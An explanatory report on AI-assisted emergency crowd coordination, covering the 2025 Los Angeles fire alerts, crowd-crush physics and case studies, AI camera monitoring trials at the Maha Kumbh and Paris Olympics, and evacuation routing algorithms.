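# Should AI systems coordinate crowds during emergencies, and with what failsafes?

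## What would it mean for an AI system to coordinate a crowd in an emergency?

Coordinating a crowd in an emergency means deciding who should move, when and by which route, and telling people while they can still act on it. The crowd may be spectators leaving a stadium on foot or families leaving a canyon by car. Commanders, police officers and building wardens do most of this work today, using loudspeakers, roadblocks and phone alerts, but software has begun to take over parts of it. A guidance system is software that gives people or vehicles instructions in an emergency on where to go, when to leave or when to wait. Its AI component may be a language model that processes incident reports, a program that detects fires in camera images, or an optimiser that selects routes.

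On the night of 7 January 2025, the Eaton Fire was burning in the foothills above Altadena, a community north-east of central Los Angeles. For about an hour from 10:22 p.m., people on the emergency radio reported that it was spreading west toward North Lake Avenue, according to the Los Angeles Times. There were signs of flames in west Altadena just before 11 p.m., but officials did not order that area to evacuate until more than four hours later. Nineteen people died in the fire, all but one of them in west Altadena.

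A guidance system with access to those radio calls could have put a warning on a duty officer's screen, or messaged residents west of the avenue to suggest that they leave and offer each of them a route. It could also have ordered them to leave. If it controlled the traffic signals too, it could have kept them green for cars heading south. Each of these actions would count as coordinating the crowd, and a sensible person might want a system to have one of these powers but not another.

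### Four levels of authority

1. The system warns staff. It passes what it has detected to a commander or a control room, and people decide everything after that.
2. The system advises individuals. An app proposes a route or a departure time, and each user may ignore it. Navigation apps work this way, including those that steered some California drivers toward wildfires in 2017.
3. The system instructs everyone. One message with official weight goes to all the people in an area, and the software decides what it says or when it goes out.
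4. The system operates equipment. It opens gates, changes signals or drives vehicles, as the software of a driverless taxi fleet does.

Whether AI should coordinate crowds may depend on the level of automation. Each higher level tends to remove a person who could have caught a mistake, but it also saves the minutes that person would have taken. If a false alarm reaches only staff, they can resolve it with a phone call, but the same alarm sent to the public as an instruction can cause a whole district to evacuate. Mistaken alerts also happen without AI. Los Angeles County sent one far beyond the danger area in the same week as the Eaton Fire. When software only warns staff, there is also a risk that nobody acts on a correct warning in time.

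The boundaries between the numbered categories are less sharp than they look. Much depends on compliance, the share of people who follow the guidance. If nearly every driver in a town follows the same app, its advice has roughly the effect of an order, even if it is formally optional. If a tired duty officer approves every alert the software drafts, the software is in practice instructing the public.

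An AI system's mistakes can also affect more people than a single warden's. A warden who misjudges the smoke sends the people in one stairwell the wrong way, while a routing program whose map doesn't show a road closure can send everybody the wrong way. This is a correlated failure, in which many people or machines go wrong at the same time for the same reason. One protection is override, the power of an authorised person to stop, change or replace the system's instructions. Another is graceful degradation, which means losing performance step by step as parts fail, without collapse or dangerous advice. For example, a system that loses its live traffic data would revert to a fixed route for each zone and tell users that it has done so, rather than keep issuing routes from hour-old data as if they were current.

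### The time-to-escape test

Fire engineers judge an evacuation by comparing two durations. The time people need to get out must be shorter than the time until conditions become deadly. In building design these are the required and the available safe egress time. With both counted from the start of the fire, the test is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{clear}} < t_{\text{deadly}}$$

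The last term on the left is clearance time, which runs from the start of an evacuation until the last person reaches safety. It includes time spent doubting the alert, phoning relatives and looking for pets.

No message can reduce clearance time below the minimum set by the route's capacity, which is the most people or vehicles that can pass a point in a given time. For example, if 3,000 cars must leave by a road with a capacity of 1,000 an hour, the last car will get out after three hours at best. Evacuations usually take longer than this minimum because flow depends on density, the number of people per square metre or vehicles per kilometre of road. Above a certain density, everyone slows down and fewer get through per minute. Telling all 3,000 drivers to go at once can therefore lengthen the evacuation, even though each of them sets off earlier.

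This form of the test separates the steps that software might improve. Cameras and radio monitoring shorten detection, automatic alerts shorten decisions and warnings, and route choice and staggered departures can shorten clearance. The right-hand side depends on the fire and the wind, and nobody knows it in advance, so a prudent planner wants a wide margin.

Evacuation alerts in the Los Angeles fires often left people very little time. MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) gives the main counts from a December 2026 review by California's State Auditor. In the Eaton Fire, one evacuation zone never received a Wireless Emergency Alert, the kind that reaches phones without any sign-up. Nine groups of zones received one only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, and all 19 of the fire's deaths occurred in those nine groups. In the Palisades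 Fire, which burned at the same time, three zones got no such alert for their evacuation orders, five got one only when the fire was within half a mile, and seven people died in those areas. The auditors did not establish that late or missing alerts contributed to any death. But at an illustrative speed of two miles an hour, a fire covers half a mile in 15 minutes, and many households need longer than that to get into the car.

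### Who coordinates now

An incident commander is in charge at the scene of an emergency, and when several agencies respond together, their leaders form a unified command. Police officers or sheriff's deputies knock on doors, direct traffic and close roads. In large buildings, wardens check their floors and direct people to the stairs. An emergency management office usually supports them by coordinating agencies and sending public alerts.

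In Los Angeles County, that office may issue alerts, commandeer supplies, and "command the aid of as many citizens" as its director thinks necessary, according to *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*, a report by the county's acting chief executive to the elected supervisors (Nicchitta, 2025). The office had broad formal authority but few people to exercise it, with 37 budgeted positions for a county of 88 cities.

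The supervisors hired McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, to review the warnings, and the firm interviewed 147 people. *LA County Releases After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* states that the purpose was not to assign blame. In its slides for the supervisors, *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), the firm reported a series of weaknesses rather than a single point of failure, above all unclear decision authority combined with a shortage of resources. The county's policies contradicted one another on who could decide on an evacuation warning or order, and law enforcement had more than 900 vacancies.

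*LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (Associated Press, 2025) described how evacuation decisions reached the public during the Palisades Fire. Fire and sheriff's officers picked the areas to evacuate and told a member of the emergency office at the command post. That person phoned or texted a colleague in the county's operations centre, who entered the areas in a vendor's software and triggered the alert. This took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with 30 to 60 under the county's older process. Only four staff members had trained on the new alert software when the fires broke out, and an experienced colleague was away at a training event.

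In its summary of the review, Los Angeles County (2025) noted that the change of software did not appear to cause significant problems during the fires. Physical conditions did more harm than the staff's lack of training. Wind grounded the aircraft that would have shown where the Eaton Fire was going. Power shutoffs, downed lines, poor mobile coverage in the mountains and perhaps smoke may explain why some residents received no alerts. Officials were overloaded rather than idle, issuing 209 evacuation warnings and orders across the two fires.

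How late the west Altadena warnings came depends on what counts as the fire's arrival. McChrystal Group emphasised the main fire front outlined by satellites, which entered the area around 5 a.m. By that measure, residents had nearly two hours to leave after the alerts. The Los Angeles Times objected that people had confirmed several spot fires there hours before any alert, so residents were in danger before anyone told them to go. The spot fires are the better marker for the time-to-escape test, because one burning house can close a street well before the front arrives.

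Another consultancy, Citygate Associates, was less critical of the officials. It found "no failure" to issue timely evacuation orders west of Lake Avenue, the local newsroom LAist reported in May 2026. The county fire department commissioned that study of its own decisions, so the finding calls for some caution. Citygate's work also turned up new evidence about a disputed call. Field staff remembered urging the unified command, shortly before midnight, to evacuate the foothills as far west as La Cañada, but the command staff didn't remember it. In an amendment to its *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), McChrystal Group placed the call at 11:23 p.m. and added two text messages sent in the minutes after it. Only two zones appeared in the texts, both already under evacuation orders, and the messages don't settle what the callers discussed. Sixteen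 months later, nobody could say for certain whether field staff had made this key recommendation. A guidance system that logged its warnings would at least have left a record of them.

This is the human baseline for judging any guidance system. A system should not have to match an ideal commander who sees everything, because west Altadena didn't have one. But the fires were also an unusually hard test of human coordination. *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds* (Becker, 2026) summarises a 723-page state review, which concluded that the fires overwhelmed a system never designed for a wind-driven conflagration. Software would have faced the same grounded aircraft and dead cell towers, and it would not have filled the 900 vacancies or decided who must sign an evacuation order. It could most clearly have removed the relay of calls and texts between the command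 post and the alert, though a shared map with a send button might do that without AI.

### What is in use in 2026

Most of the AI now used on wildfires warns staff. WSOC-TV's *AI technology helps firefighters detect wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) describes software in California that processes camera data to help pinpoint a new fire's coordinates, in some cases before the first emergency call. CAL FIRE, the state's fire agency, uses AI mapping to track buildings, evacuation routes and defensible space (the cleared strip around a house) over 31 million acres, according to FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026). The mapping also belongs at the staff level, though much of its value comes before a fire starts. Google similarly shares flash-flood forecasts with emergency agencies. According to Engadget's *Google built a flash-flood prediction tool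 using Gemini and old news reports*, the model flags risk only for areas of 20 square kilometres, which is too coarse to choose between two streets.

Watch Duty, a non-profit whose wildfire app millions of people relied on during the Los Angeles fires, works at two levels. Its trained reporters listen to fire radio and post what they can verify. When Watch Duty (2026) announced that Google engineers would help build a transcription tool on Gemini, Google's AI model, it explained that a major fire in Los Angeles County can occupy more than 20 frequencies at once. *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (Andersson and Chew, 2026) reports that the tool turns noisy radio into text and spots the dispatch of crews to a fire in under 30 seconds. Gemini thus warns staff, and the reporters then check the information and advise the public, sometimes with notifications that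 sound even on a silenced phone.

The results so far are encouraging, but they don't measure how much sooner people got out. EcoPortal's *Una herramienta de Google convierte las comunicaciones de emergencia en alertas* (2026) reports that the share of volunteer reporters satisfied with their radio transcription tools rose from 35.3 to 92.3 percent, and that the alerts helped people evacuate during sleeping hours when the Railroad Fire struck Washington state in July 2026. On the night of the Eaton Fire, a tool like this might have shown the 10:22 p.m. radio calls to many more people within a minute, but officials would still have had to issue the evacuation order.

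AwareCA, which Intera released in October 2026 with CAL FIRE and other state agencies, operates at the advisory level. The app maps fires, evacuation orders and shelters, and sends alerts for places the user has registered. *AwareCA app* (Lee, 2026) describes a channel for information that agencies upload themselves, and the developer tells users to put local authorities' instructions first. The app's main contribution is to relay decisions made by people to residents with less rumour.

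None of these tools instructs everyone or operates equipment on its own. The county's alert software can reach a whole district, but in January 2025 a person entered the zones and triggered the message. Even research on where to send fire crews stops at recommendations. In *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026), Jason Fallon, who heads wildfire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, says that officials remain in control of strategy and action. He says a model can miss, for example, that the residents at the far end of a road have no vehicles and need help to leave, because "it only knows what we can provide to it." A clearance time based on the number of cars also leaves out anyone who cannot drive away. Most of the 31 people who died in the Los Angeles fires were over 50 or had potential disabilities.

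## How do deadly crushes form, and can AI monitoring prevent them?

A ramp or doorway lets only so many people through per minute, just as a canyon road limits how many cars can leave. Overcrowding a ramp or doorway is more dangerous than overcrowding a road, because people packed tightly enough can suffocate. Many crushes happen at festivals and pilgrimages with no fire, flood or other threat besides the crowd itself.

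### Flow, density and loss of control

The flow through a passage is the number of people who cross each metre of its width per second. It equals density multiplied by walking speed:

$$J = \rho v$$

In a nearly empty corridor, people walk freely, so each extra person adds to the flow. As the corridor fills, people shorten their steps and slow down. Above a certain density, the loss of speed outweighs the gain in numbers and the flow falls. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (Helbing and Mukerji, 2012) uses a maximum flow of 1.225 people per metre of width per second, reached at 1.75 people per square metre. That implies a speed of 0.7 metres per second, roughly half an ordinary walking pace. A crowd at 4 people per square metre moving at 0.2 metres per second has a flow of 0.8, about a third less, even though it is more than twice as dense.

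Published capacities don't agree well. Helbing and Mukerji summarise a report by the crowd-safety specialist G. Keith Still, which gives 82 people per metre per minute as the highest acceptable flow. They describe this as considerably below the possible maximum, but the capacity of 1.225 people per metre per second, which comes from a different source, is only 73.5 a minute. A guidance system that filled an exit to 95 percent of a textbook capacity would be treating that figure as more precise than it is.

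The curve also has limits. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) explains that until 2007, theorists assumed each density had one corresponding flow. This is roughly true at low and medium densities, but not in very dense crowds, where people no longer choose how they move.

Still's report puts the start of serious risk at 4 to 5 people per square metre, when congestion can build quickly and people easily stumble. According to the engineer John Fruin, a crowd becomes almost a fluid at about 7 people per square metre, and shock waves can throw people three metres or more and lift them out of their shoes. Massey University's *How data-based tools can prevent crowd crushes* (2023) gives 8 to 10 as the range in which people in a crowd of several thousand lose control of their movement. The figures probably differ partly because the sources define danger differently, since someone who stumbles easily still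 has more control than someone lifted off the ground.

Deadly crushes form when people are packed so tightly that their bodies touch on all sides. In a looser crowd, a person who is nudged absorbs the push by taking a step, but in a packed one there is no room to step, so the force passes to the next person and small pushes from many people add up. Helbing and Mukerji point out that this can happen without anyone pushing on purpose. If someone falls, the people behind the gap lose the support in front of them while the pressure at their backs continues, and they fall too. Victims usually die of compressive asphyxia, in which pressure on the chest or the weight of others on top stops them breathing.

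Video from the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, shows how abruptly a crowd's motion can change. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013) describes a packed crowd that was advancing in stop-and-go waves until its motion suddenly became irregular and threw pilgrims in all directions. People fell, those behind couldn't stop, and the area of fallen pilgrims grew. Helbing calls this irregular motion crowd turbulence.

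### The social force model

Engineers use simulations to estimate how a crowd will move through a building or a festival site. Many of these descend from the social force model, which treats a pedestrian as a particle that wants to go somewhere. Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár introduced it in 1995. The best-known version comes from Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (2000), who added the physical forces between bodies. For pedestrian $i$ the equation is

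$$m_i\frac{d\mathbf{v}_i}{dt} = m_i\frac{v_i^0\mathbf{e}_i^0-\mathbf{v}_i}{\tau_i} + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{f}_{ij} + \sum_W \mathbf{f}_{iW}$$

The left side is mass times acceleration. The first term on the right is the person's own drive, which depends on the gap between the velocity they want, with speed $v_i^0$ in direction $\mathbf{e}_i^0$, and their current velocity $\mathbf{v}_i$. The constant $\tau_i$, about half a second, sets how quickly they try to close that gap. For a stationary 80-kilogram person who wants to walk at 1 metre per second, the drive is 160 newtons. The two sums add the forces from other people $j$ and from walls $W$.

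The force from one neighbour has three parts:

$$\mathbf{f}_{ij} = \left\{A_i e^{(r_{ij}-d_{ij})/B_i} + k\,g(r_{ij}-d_{ij})\right\}\mathbf{n}_{ij} + \kappa\, g(r_{ij}-d_{ij})\,\Delta v^t_{ji}\,\mathbf{t}_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two people's centres and $r_{ij}$ is the sum of their radii. The vector $\mathbf{n}_{ij}$ points from the neighbour to the person, and $\mathbf{t}_{ij}$ is perpendicular to it. The function $g$ is zero until the bodies touch and then equals their overlap.

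- The exponential term is the wish to keep one's distance. It reaches 2,000 newtons when the bodies just touch and shrinks to about 37 percent of its value with every 8 centimetres of gap.
- The term with $k$ is the body's resistance to compression. One centimetre of overlap produces 1,200 newtons.
- The term with $\kappa$ is friction between people who slide past each other, and it grows with the difference $\Delta v^t_{ji}$ in their sideways speeds.

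Walls exert the same kinds of force, except that a wall doesn't move.

These values show how pressure builds at the front. Suppose people stand in single file behind a closed barrier and all still want to move forward. Each person's push adds to the force on the front person. If everyone is only trying to walk at 1 metre per second, it takes 13 people (13 × 160 = 2,080 newtons) to overcome the 2,000-newton repulsion and press the front person against the barrier. At a desired speed of 5 metres per second, it takes three.

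### Faster is slower

Helbing and colleagues simulated 200 people leaving a room of 15 by 15 metres through an exit one metre wide. Raising everyone's desired speed shortened the evacuation at first, but above 1.5 metres per second it lengthened it, which is known as the "faster is slower" effect. People reached the door faster than they could pass through it, and friction locked them into an arch that blocked the exit until the arch broke and released a handful at once.

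Impatience can feed it. In an extension of the model, a delayed person's desired speed $v_i^0$ rises from a starting value toward a maximum:

$$v_i^0 = v_i^{\text{start}} + p_i\,(v_i^{\text{max}} - v_i^{\text{start}}), \qquad p_i = 1-\frac{\bar v_i}{v_i^0}$$

Here $\bar v_i$ is the person's average speed in the direction they want to go. Someone who makes only half the progress they want has $p_i = 0.5$, so their desired speed is halfway to the maximum. Waiting makes people push, which slows the exit and makes the wait longer. Helbing and colleagues concluded that large crowds need wide exits and no counterflow.

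*Simulating dynamical features of escape panic* fitted its model to ordinary pedestrian flows but could find no suitable data on escape panics to test it. Haghani and Ronchi (2023), in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*, report that some later experiments confirmed the model's prediction that people who rush for an exit get out more slowly, and others contradicted it. In one controlled trial, participants told to leave forcefully but without aggression got out at a significantly higher rate than those who left calmly and patiently. Haghani ran that trial, so he is partly reviewing his own work.

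Their conceptual objection seems stronger. Nobody can observe the desired speed of a person stuck in a queue, so it is hard to say where a real crowd sits on the simulated curve. People who push without aggression may always be on the part of the curve where more effort shortens the evacuation. Haghani and Ronchi also reject the word "panic" in the original title. *Evacuation Dynamics* (2008), an earlier review, likewise found that irrational and unsocial behaviour is rare in evacuations.

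A guidance system therefore shouldn't rely on this simulation to tell every queue to slow down. Severe pushing at a narrow door may well block it, but ordinary urgency may get people out sooner. The advice about wide exits and counterflow is better supported because it doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve.

### What the San Fermín crowd does

Experimenters can't pack volunteers together until they lose control, and field studies are rare because data from dense crowds are hard to collect, as *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) notes. The San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, gives researchers a predictable dense crowd to study. At the same hour every 6 July, more than 5,000 people squeeze into a square about 50 metres by 20 for the opening ceremony.

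For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (*Nature*, 2025), Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the ceremony from balconies in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They corrected the images for perspective, measured density with automatic head detection, and tracked shifts in the image to get the speed and direction of movement across the square. By the opening at noon, the average density was close to 6 people per square metre, with local peaks of 9.

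About half an hour before the opening, when the average density passed 4.0 people per square metre (give or take 0.5), groups of hundreds abruptly began to move together in slow circles. Each circle took about 18 seconds, with no music or signal to set the rhythm. Gu and colleagues saw no one actively pushing at these densities, only people trying to protect themselves. Such a group could weigh more than 10 tonnes.

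Their explanation treats the crowd as a single mass with velocity $\mathbf{v}$ and displacement $\mathbf{u}$:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = -\gamma\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{p} - k\mathbf{u}$$

The first term is drag against the ground, the last is the spring-like resistance of walls and neighbours, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the force people produce with their feet as they brace and step. This force tends to line up with any existing motion and strengthen it, but it also turns away from the direction of flow. The motion follows the force round, so the crowd moves in a circle instead of swaying back and forth. The model in *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) instead represents people losing and regaining their balance, and it also produces circles, each lasting about 12 seconds. Because both models produce circles, observing them isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

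The rhythm depends on the width of the space. When security staff split the San Fermín crowd in two after the opening, each half circled faster in proportion to how much narrower its space was. Gu and colleagues found the same circling in video from the start of the 2010 Love Parade disaster, at about 8 people per square metre. They conclude that such motion is periodic, whereas Helbing described it as turbulent. This matters for monitoring because software can look for a regular rhythm in raw video without counting or tracking anyone.

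The researchers who filmed the San Fermín crowd propose an alarm triggered by rhythmic circling, which they say is detectable while people are still moving by less than a body's width. But the crowd began circling in every year they filmed, and they describe it as safe, so the alarm would have gone off at all four ceremonies. An alarm could be a good reason to stop letting people into the square, but it is poor evidence that a deadly crush is imminent.

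### How a push might spread

Liu, Jiao and Yu at McGill University modelled an earlier stage, in which scattered pushing becomes a wave (Chaos, Solitons & Fractals, 2026). Each simulated person has a level of "emotion" that rises as physical contact continues, and the person starts pushing once it passes a threshold. Neighbours then begin to push in time with each other. The model treats each body as an inverted pendulum, a weight balanced on a pivot, so an imbalance can travel through the crowd before anyone falls.

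In these simulations the most dangerous places were beside the exits, not directly in front of them. Pushing and injuries fell when the virtual security staff spread out within the high-risk areas. Liu and colleagues also derived a formula for the largest number of people who can leave safely, given the exit's width, the number of security units and the initial share of pushers. An organiser can measure the width and count the security units but would have to guess the share of pushers.

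The practical advice in McGill University's *McGill-led study could help event organizers prevent crowd crushes and stampedes* (2026) includes barriers, more space between people, phased entry and exit, and intervention while pressure is building. Most of this would make sense even if the emotional part of the model were wrong, as it may be for some crowds. The San Fermín crowd, for example, began to circle without visible pushing. Letting fewer people in would still help such a crowd, even if calming the people who push would do little.

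### The Love Parade, 2010

On 24 July 2010, 21 people died and more than 500 were injured at the Love Parade, a dance-music festival in Duisburg, Germany. Helbing and Mukerji reconstructed the day from public documents and hundreds of videos. The organisers had fenced off a former freight yard of about 100,000 square metres. Visitors could enter and leave only through a tunnel and a ramp that led up from the middle of it.

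Even as planned, the crowd was too large for the ramp. The organisers expected 145,000 people to pass in both directions in the hour from 17:00. The ramp was 10.59 metres wide at its narrowest usable point, between fences. Using a flow he considered acceptable, 82 people per metre per minute, Still calculated a safe maximum of 52,103 people an hour, little more than a third of the planned number.

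The actual flows, though, were 30 to 50 percent below the organisers' forecast, and no significant queue formed at the fences until police began controlling movement there. The festival ground was not full either. Helbing and Mukerji estimate that it held at most 175,000 people, an average of 1.75 per square metre. A monitoring system that reported only the site average would have shown a comfortable density all afternoon.

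The jam began at the top of the ramp. Building work had delayed the opening by about an hour, and slow-moving music trucks then obstructed people as they arrived. By 14:42 the jam reached almost down to the tunnel. The crowd manager asked the police for help at 15:16, but radios and phones worked badly, and the police were changing shifts. From 15:50 officers formed cordons across both arms of the tunnel, and soon after 16:00 they formed another across the middle of the ramp. They planned to hold people back for about ten minutes while the jam cleared.

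It didn't clear, because many people were now trying to leave. The crowd outside the tunnel cordons kept growing until the eastern cordon gave way at about 16:14 and the western one at about 16:21. The cordon on the ramp stayed closed until 16:24, with arriving visitors packed below it and departing visitors above. Waves of involuntary movement appeared at about 16:34. People were on the ground before 16:48, and the first reports of deaths came at 17:02. Staff in the city's operations room were still calling the event a success at 17:15.

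Helbing and Mukerji judge that mass panic was "most likely not the cause" of the crush. The videos show no sudden rush in one direction. Visitors did climb a pole, a container and a narrow staircase, which could have looked like a mob forcing its way in, but mostly after the closed ramp had begun filling from below. Their account is a qualitative reading of public footage, and the released surveillance video stops at 16:40. Even so, the sequence of cordons explains how a deadly density could build up without a stampede.

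More than 3,000 police officers were on duty, with cameras above the ramp and a helicopter overhead, but they had few ways to reduce the danger they could see. The ramp had no working loudspeakers, and the tunnel cordons stopped people from leaving as well as arriving. By the time visitors were screaming, the people around them had no room to step back, and those in the tunnel couldn't see what was wrong.

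Crowd control therefore has to start earlier and farther from the crowded area. Closing a gate next to a crowded place can move the crush to the gate. People waiting at the Duisburg entry points were reporting trouble breathing as early as 13:40, long before the ramp became critical. Telling people in the city not to set out for the festival and opening a separate exit might have been a better response to the jam at 14:42. Police cars did not start announcing that the festival was full until about 16:40.

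Helbing and Mukerji list warning signs and the action staff should take for each. When people begin to accumulate, staff should limit the inflow and find the cause. When jams grow, they should redirect people, and when stop-and-go waves appear, they should open emergency routes. Once people can no longer move freely, staff should evacuate them. Cameras can help most with the early signs. Massey University explains that density and inflow together can be used to estimate the time left before a crowd becomes critical, which may be only minutes on a blocked ramp.

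### Monitoring at the Maha Kumbh and the Paris Olympics

India tried this kind of monitoring in January 2025 at the Maha Kumbh, a six-week Hindu festival in Prayagraj. The organisers installed about 2,760 cameras and used AI to estimate crowd numbers and warn of surges. Before dawn on 29 January, a crush killed nearly 40 people, by early counts. Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025) quotes a senior official who says the cameras sent timely alerts from every junction but "there were not enough policemen on the ground" to stop the jam. A police official describes a second crush across the river, where few officers were available.

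This is plausible, and it resembles Duisburg, where people also saw trouble before they could act. But both officials spoke anonymously, and people who have bought a heavily advertised system have a reason to blame something else. A log of alerts with times and places would show whether the warnings came early enough to redirect anyone. If they came after the junctions had jammed, more police might not have helped much.

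A French trial produced better numbers. A law of May 2023 allowed the police, transport operators and towns to run detection software on live video at large events until March 2025. The software warned staff of events such as high density, intrusion or abandoned bags, and a human operator decided what to do. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the official Comité d'évaluation, evaluated the trial. The table gives its density results for the Paris police, the city's transport operator RATP and the national railway SNCF.

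| Operator and event | Density alerts | False alerts | Alerts useful to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) | no separate figure for density |
| RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 0 | no figure |

About nine in ten alerts were correct, which is respectable precision. For safety, recall (the share of dangerous situations that trigger an alert) matters at least as much. The operators rarely measured it, because someone would have had to watch the same video and note what the software missed. SNCF did review one episode, the difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024. None of the cameras set up to detect density had a view that could have shown overcrowding.

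High thresholds also help explain the low number of false alerts. Operators often set the software to send an alert only when, for example, more than ten people were packed at over 5 per square metre. The crowd at San Fermín began to move in circles at about 4 per square metre. Such a setting may suit a station, because a few people crowding a metro door are in much less danger than thousands in a closed square. At a festival, the same alert could come after the crowd had begun to move as one mass. The committee also found that the software sometimes had trouble counting people who stood very close together, which is a serious weakness in a crush detector.

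The software was worse at detecting later signs of a disaster. It found so few crowd surges that the committee couldn't judge its performance. It was so bad at detecting people who had fallen that the Paris police dropped that feature before the Games, and in Cannes it once mistook a kerb for a person on the ground.

Few alerts were useful, even when they were correct. RATP counted 305 correct density alerts and found one relevant to its operations. During the Paralympics, the Paris police control room acted on 55 of its 431 alerts of all types. At the Cannes Film Festival, a different company's software was on trial and raised 37,194 alarms. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Staff who spend two weeks dismissing alarms are likely to respond more slowly to one that requires action.

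The committee called the operational value of the trial limited but real, and observed that this value was lower where many police were already present. In *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, published in the journal of a French civil liberties group, the legal scholar Dumortier (2026) notes that members of parliament and the committee did not see the software as contributing significantly to the security of the Games. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, although the operators who used it all praised it. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house, has examined a bill for the 2030 Winter Games that provides for another trial.

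### From correct alerts to lives saved

None of these figures shows that monitoring prevented a death. Paris had no crowd disaster, and its alert counts come without a comparison to similar events that didn't use the software. The Maha Kumbh did have a disaster, but the only accounts of the alerts there come from officials. Massey University describes the crush in Seoul on 29 October 2022 as one of several recent disasters without live density monitoring, and its researchers argue that such tools can prevent others. They may be right, but one of them has built a camera system of this kind, and a disaster without monitoring doesn't prove that monitoring would have averted it. Helbing and Mukerji credit the lessons of past disasters with significant improvements in crowd management at the Hajj, but they don't separate out what cameras contributed.

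A trial that counted deaths would be impractically large. Suppose one big event in 1,000 ends in a fatal crush and monitoring halves the risk. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 events with monitoring and as many without.

A smaller trial could test whether alerts help staff control crowding. An organiser could install the same software at a dozen comparable entrances and randomly choose half of them to receive alerts. At the other half, the software would only record, unless the crowd passed an agreed danger level, when it would alert staff at any entrance. The organiser could then compare how soon staff slowed the inflow and how high the density rose. If the entrances with alerts did no better, the organiser should probably spend next on more stewards or a working loudspeaker.

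## How does an algorithm decide who should take which route?

Once staff have noticed a danger and can contact people, they still have to decide where to send them. The nearest exit may not have the capacity for everyone. A routing algorithm calculates where to send people by weighing the length of each route against the number of people or vehicles it can carry.

### From a map to a network

In mathematics, a network is a set of points joined by links. In a road network, the points are junctions and the links are the stretches of road between them, with a separate link for each direction of a two-way street. Each link has a travel time and a capacity. People start at some of the points, and other points are safe places, such as a shelter or the edge of town.

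A floor plan takes more work, since a large room has no junctions. *IoT-based Emergency Evacuation Systems* (2020) lays a roughly square grid over the plan of a building with 29 rooms and four main corridors, then adds links wherever people can pass. Doors usually have the lowest capacity. At the maximum flow that Helbing and Mukerji use, a door one metre wide lets through about 73 people a minute.

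The simplest calculation on such a network finds the quickest path from each point to safety. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published the standard method in 1959. Dijkstra's algorithm works outward from a starting point. At each step it takes the nearest point it hasn't yet dealt with and checks whether going through that point gives a quicker route to its neighbours. The method is fast and exact, but it uses only travel times, so it gives the same route for one car as for 10,000.

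### A copy for every minute

To avoid overloading a road, a planner has to track how much of its capacity is free at each moment. *Simulation-Assisted Optimization for Large-Scale Evacuation Planning with Congestion-Dependent Delays* (2022) gives a small example. Two neighbourhoods each have a road to the same junction, and a single road leads from there to safety. Each road admits one car per time step. If both neighbourhoods send a car at every step, neither overloads its own road, but the plan fails because two cars reach the junction together and only one can drive on.

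The usual remedy is a time-expanded network, which contains a separate copy of every point for each minute. A road that takes ten minutes to drive becomes a series of links, one from its start in minute 1 to its end in minute 11, the next from minute 2 to minute 12, and so on. Each of these links can carry only as many cars as the road admits in one minute. Extra links from each point to its copy a minute later represent waiting.

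Because the links now contain all the timing, the planner can treat the evacuation as an ordinary maximum-flow problem, as *Evacuation Planning on Time-Expanded Networks with Integrated Wildfire Information* (2024) explains. This means sending as much traffic as possible from the starting points to safety without exceeding any link's capacity. Road closures are easy to include. If forecasters expect fire to reach a road at minute 20, the planner deletes every copy of the road that would still have cars on it after that.

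The drawback is size. Modelling a three-hour evacuation in one-minute steps requires 181 copies of each junction, so a map with 500 junctions becomes 90,500 points. *Improved Algorithms for the Evacuation Route Planning Problem* (2016) cites an exact method whose worst-case running time grows with the sixth power of the evacuation's length. Doubling the length could therefore multiply the computing time by 64, a serious problem for anyone who has to replan while a fire is moving.

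### The two-road town

In 1958 the mathematicians Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson showed that a planner can do without the copies when everyone starts at one place and heads for one destination. They asked how many cars can arrive by a given deadline $T$. Suppose cars enter route $P$ at a steady rate $x_P$ from the start. The first one arrives after the route's travel time $\tau_P$, and cars then keep arriving until the deadline. The total over all routes is

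$$N(T) = \sum_P x_P\,(T-\tau_P)$$

Skutella (2023), in *Transshipments over time, submodular functions, and discrete Newton*, sets out the algorithm in three steps:

1. Find the steady flow that makes this total as large as possible without overloading any link.
2. Split that flow into separate routes.
3. Send cars into each route at its own rate for as long as they can still arrive by the deadline.

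Finding the shortest deadline for evacuating a known number of cars is called the quickest-flow problem. According to *Faster Algorithms for Evacuation Problems in Networks with the Single Sink* (2023), the basic approach is to find the shortest feasible deadline first and then work out the flow that meets it.

Take a town with 1,200 cars, all ready to leave at minute 0. Road A takes 10 minutes and carries 30 cars a minute. Road B takes 20 minutes and carries 20 cars a minute. By minute 30, A can deliver 600 cars and B 200, which is too few. By minute 40, they can deliver 900 and 400, which is more than enough. The exact answer solves

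$$30(T-10) + 20(T-20) = 1{,}200$$

so $50T = 1{,}900$ and $T = 38$. Road A carries 840 cars and road B carries 360. The time-expanded network gives the same result. By minute 38 there is time for 28 one-minute batches of 30 cars on A and 18 batches of 20 cars on B, which makes 1,200.

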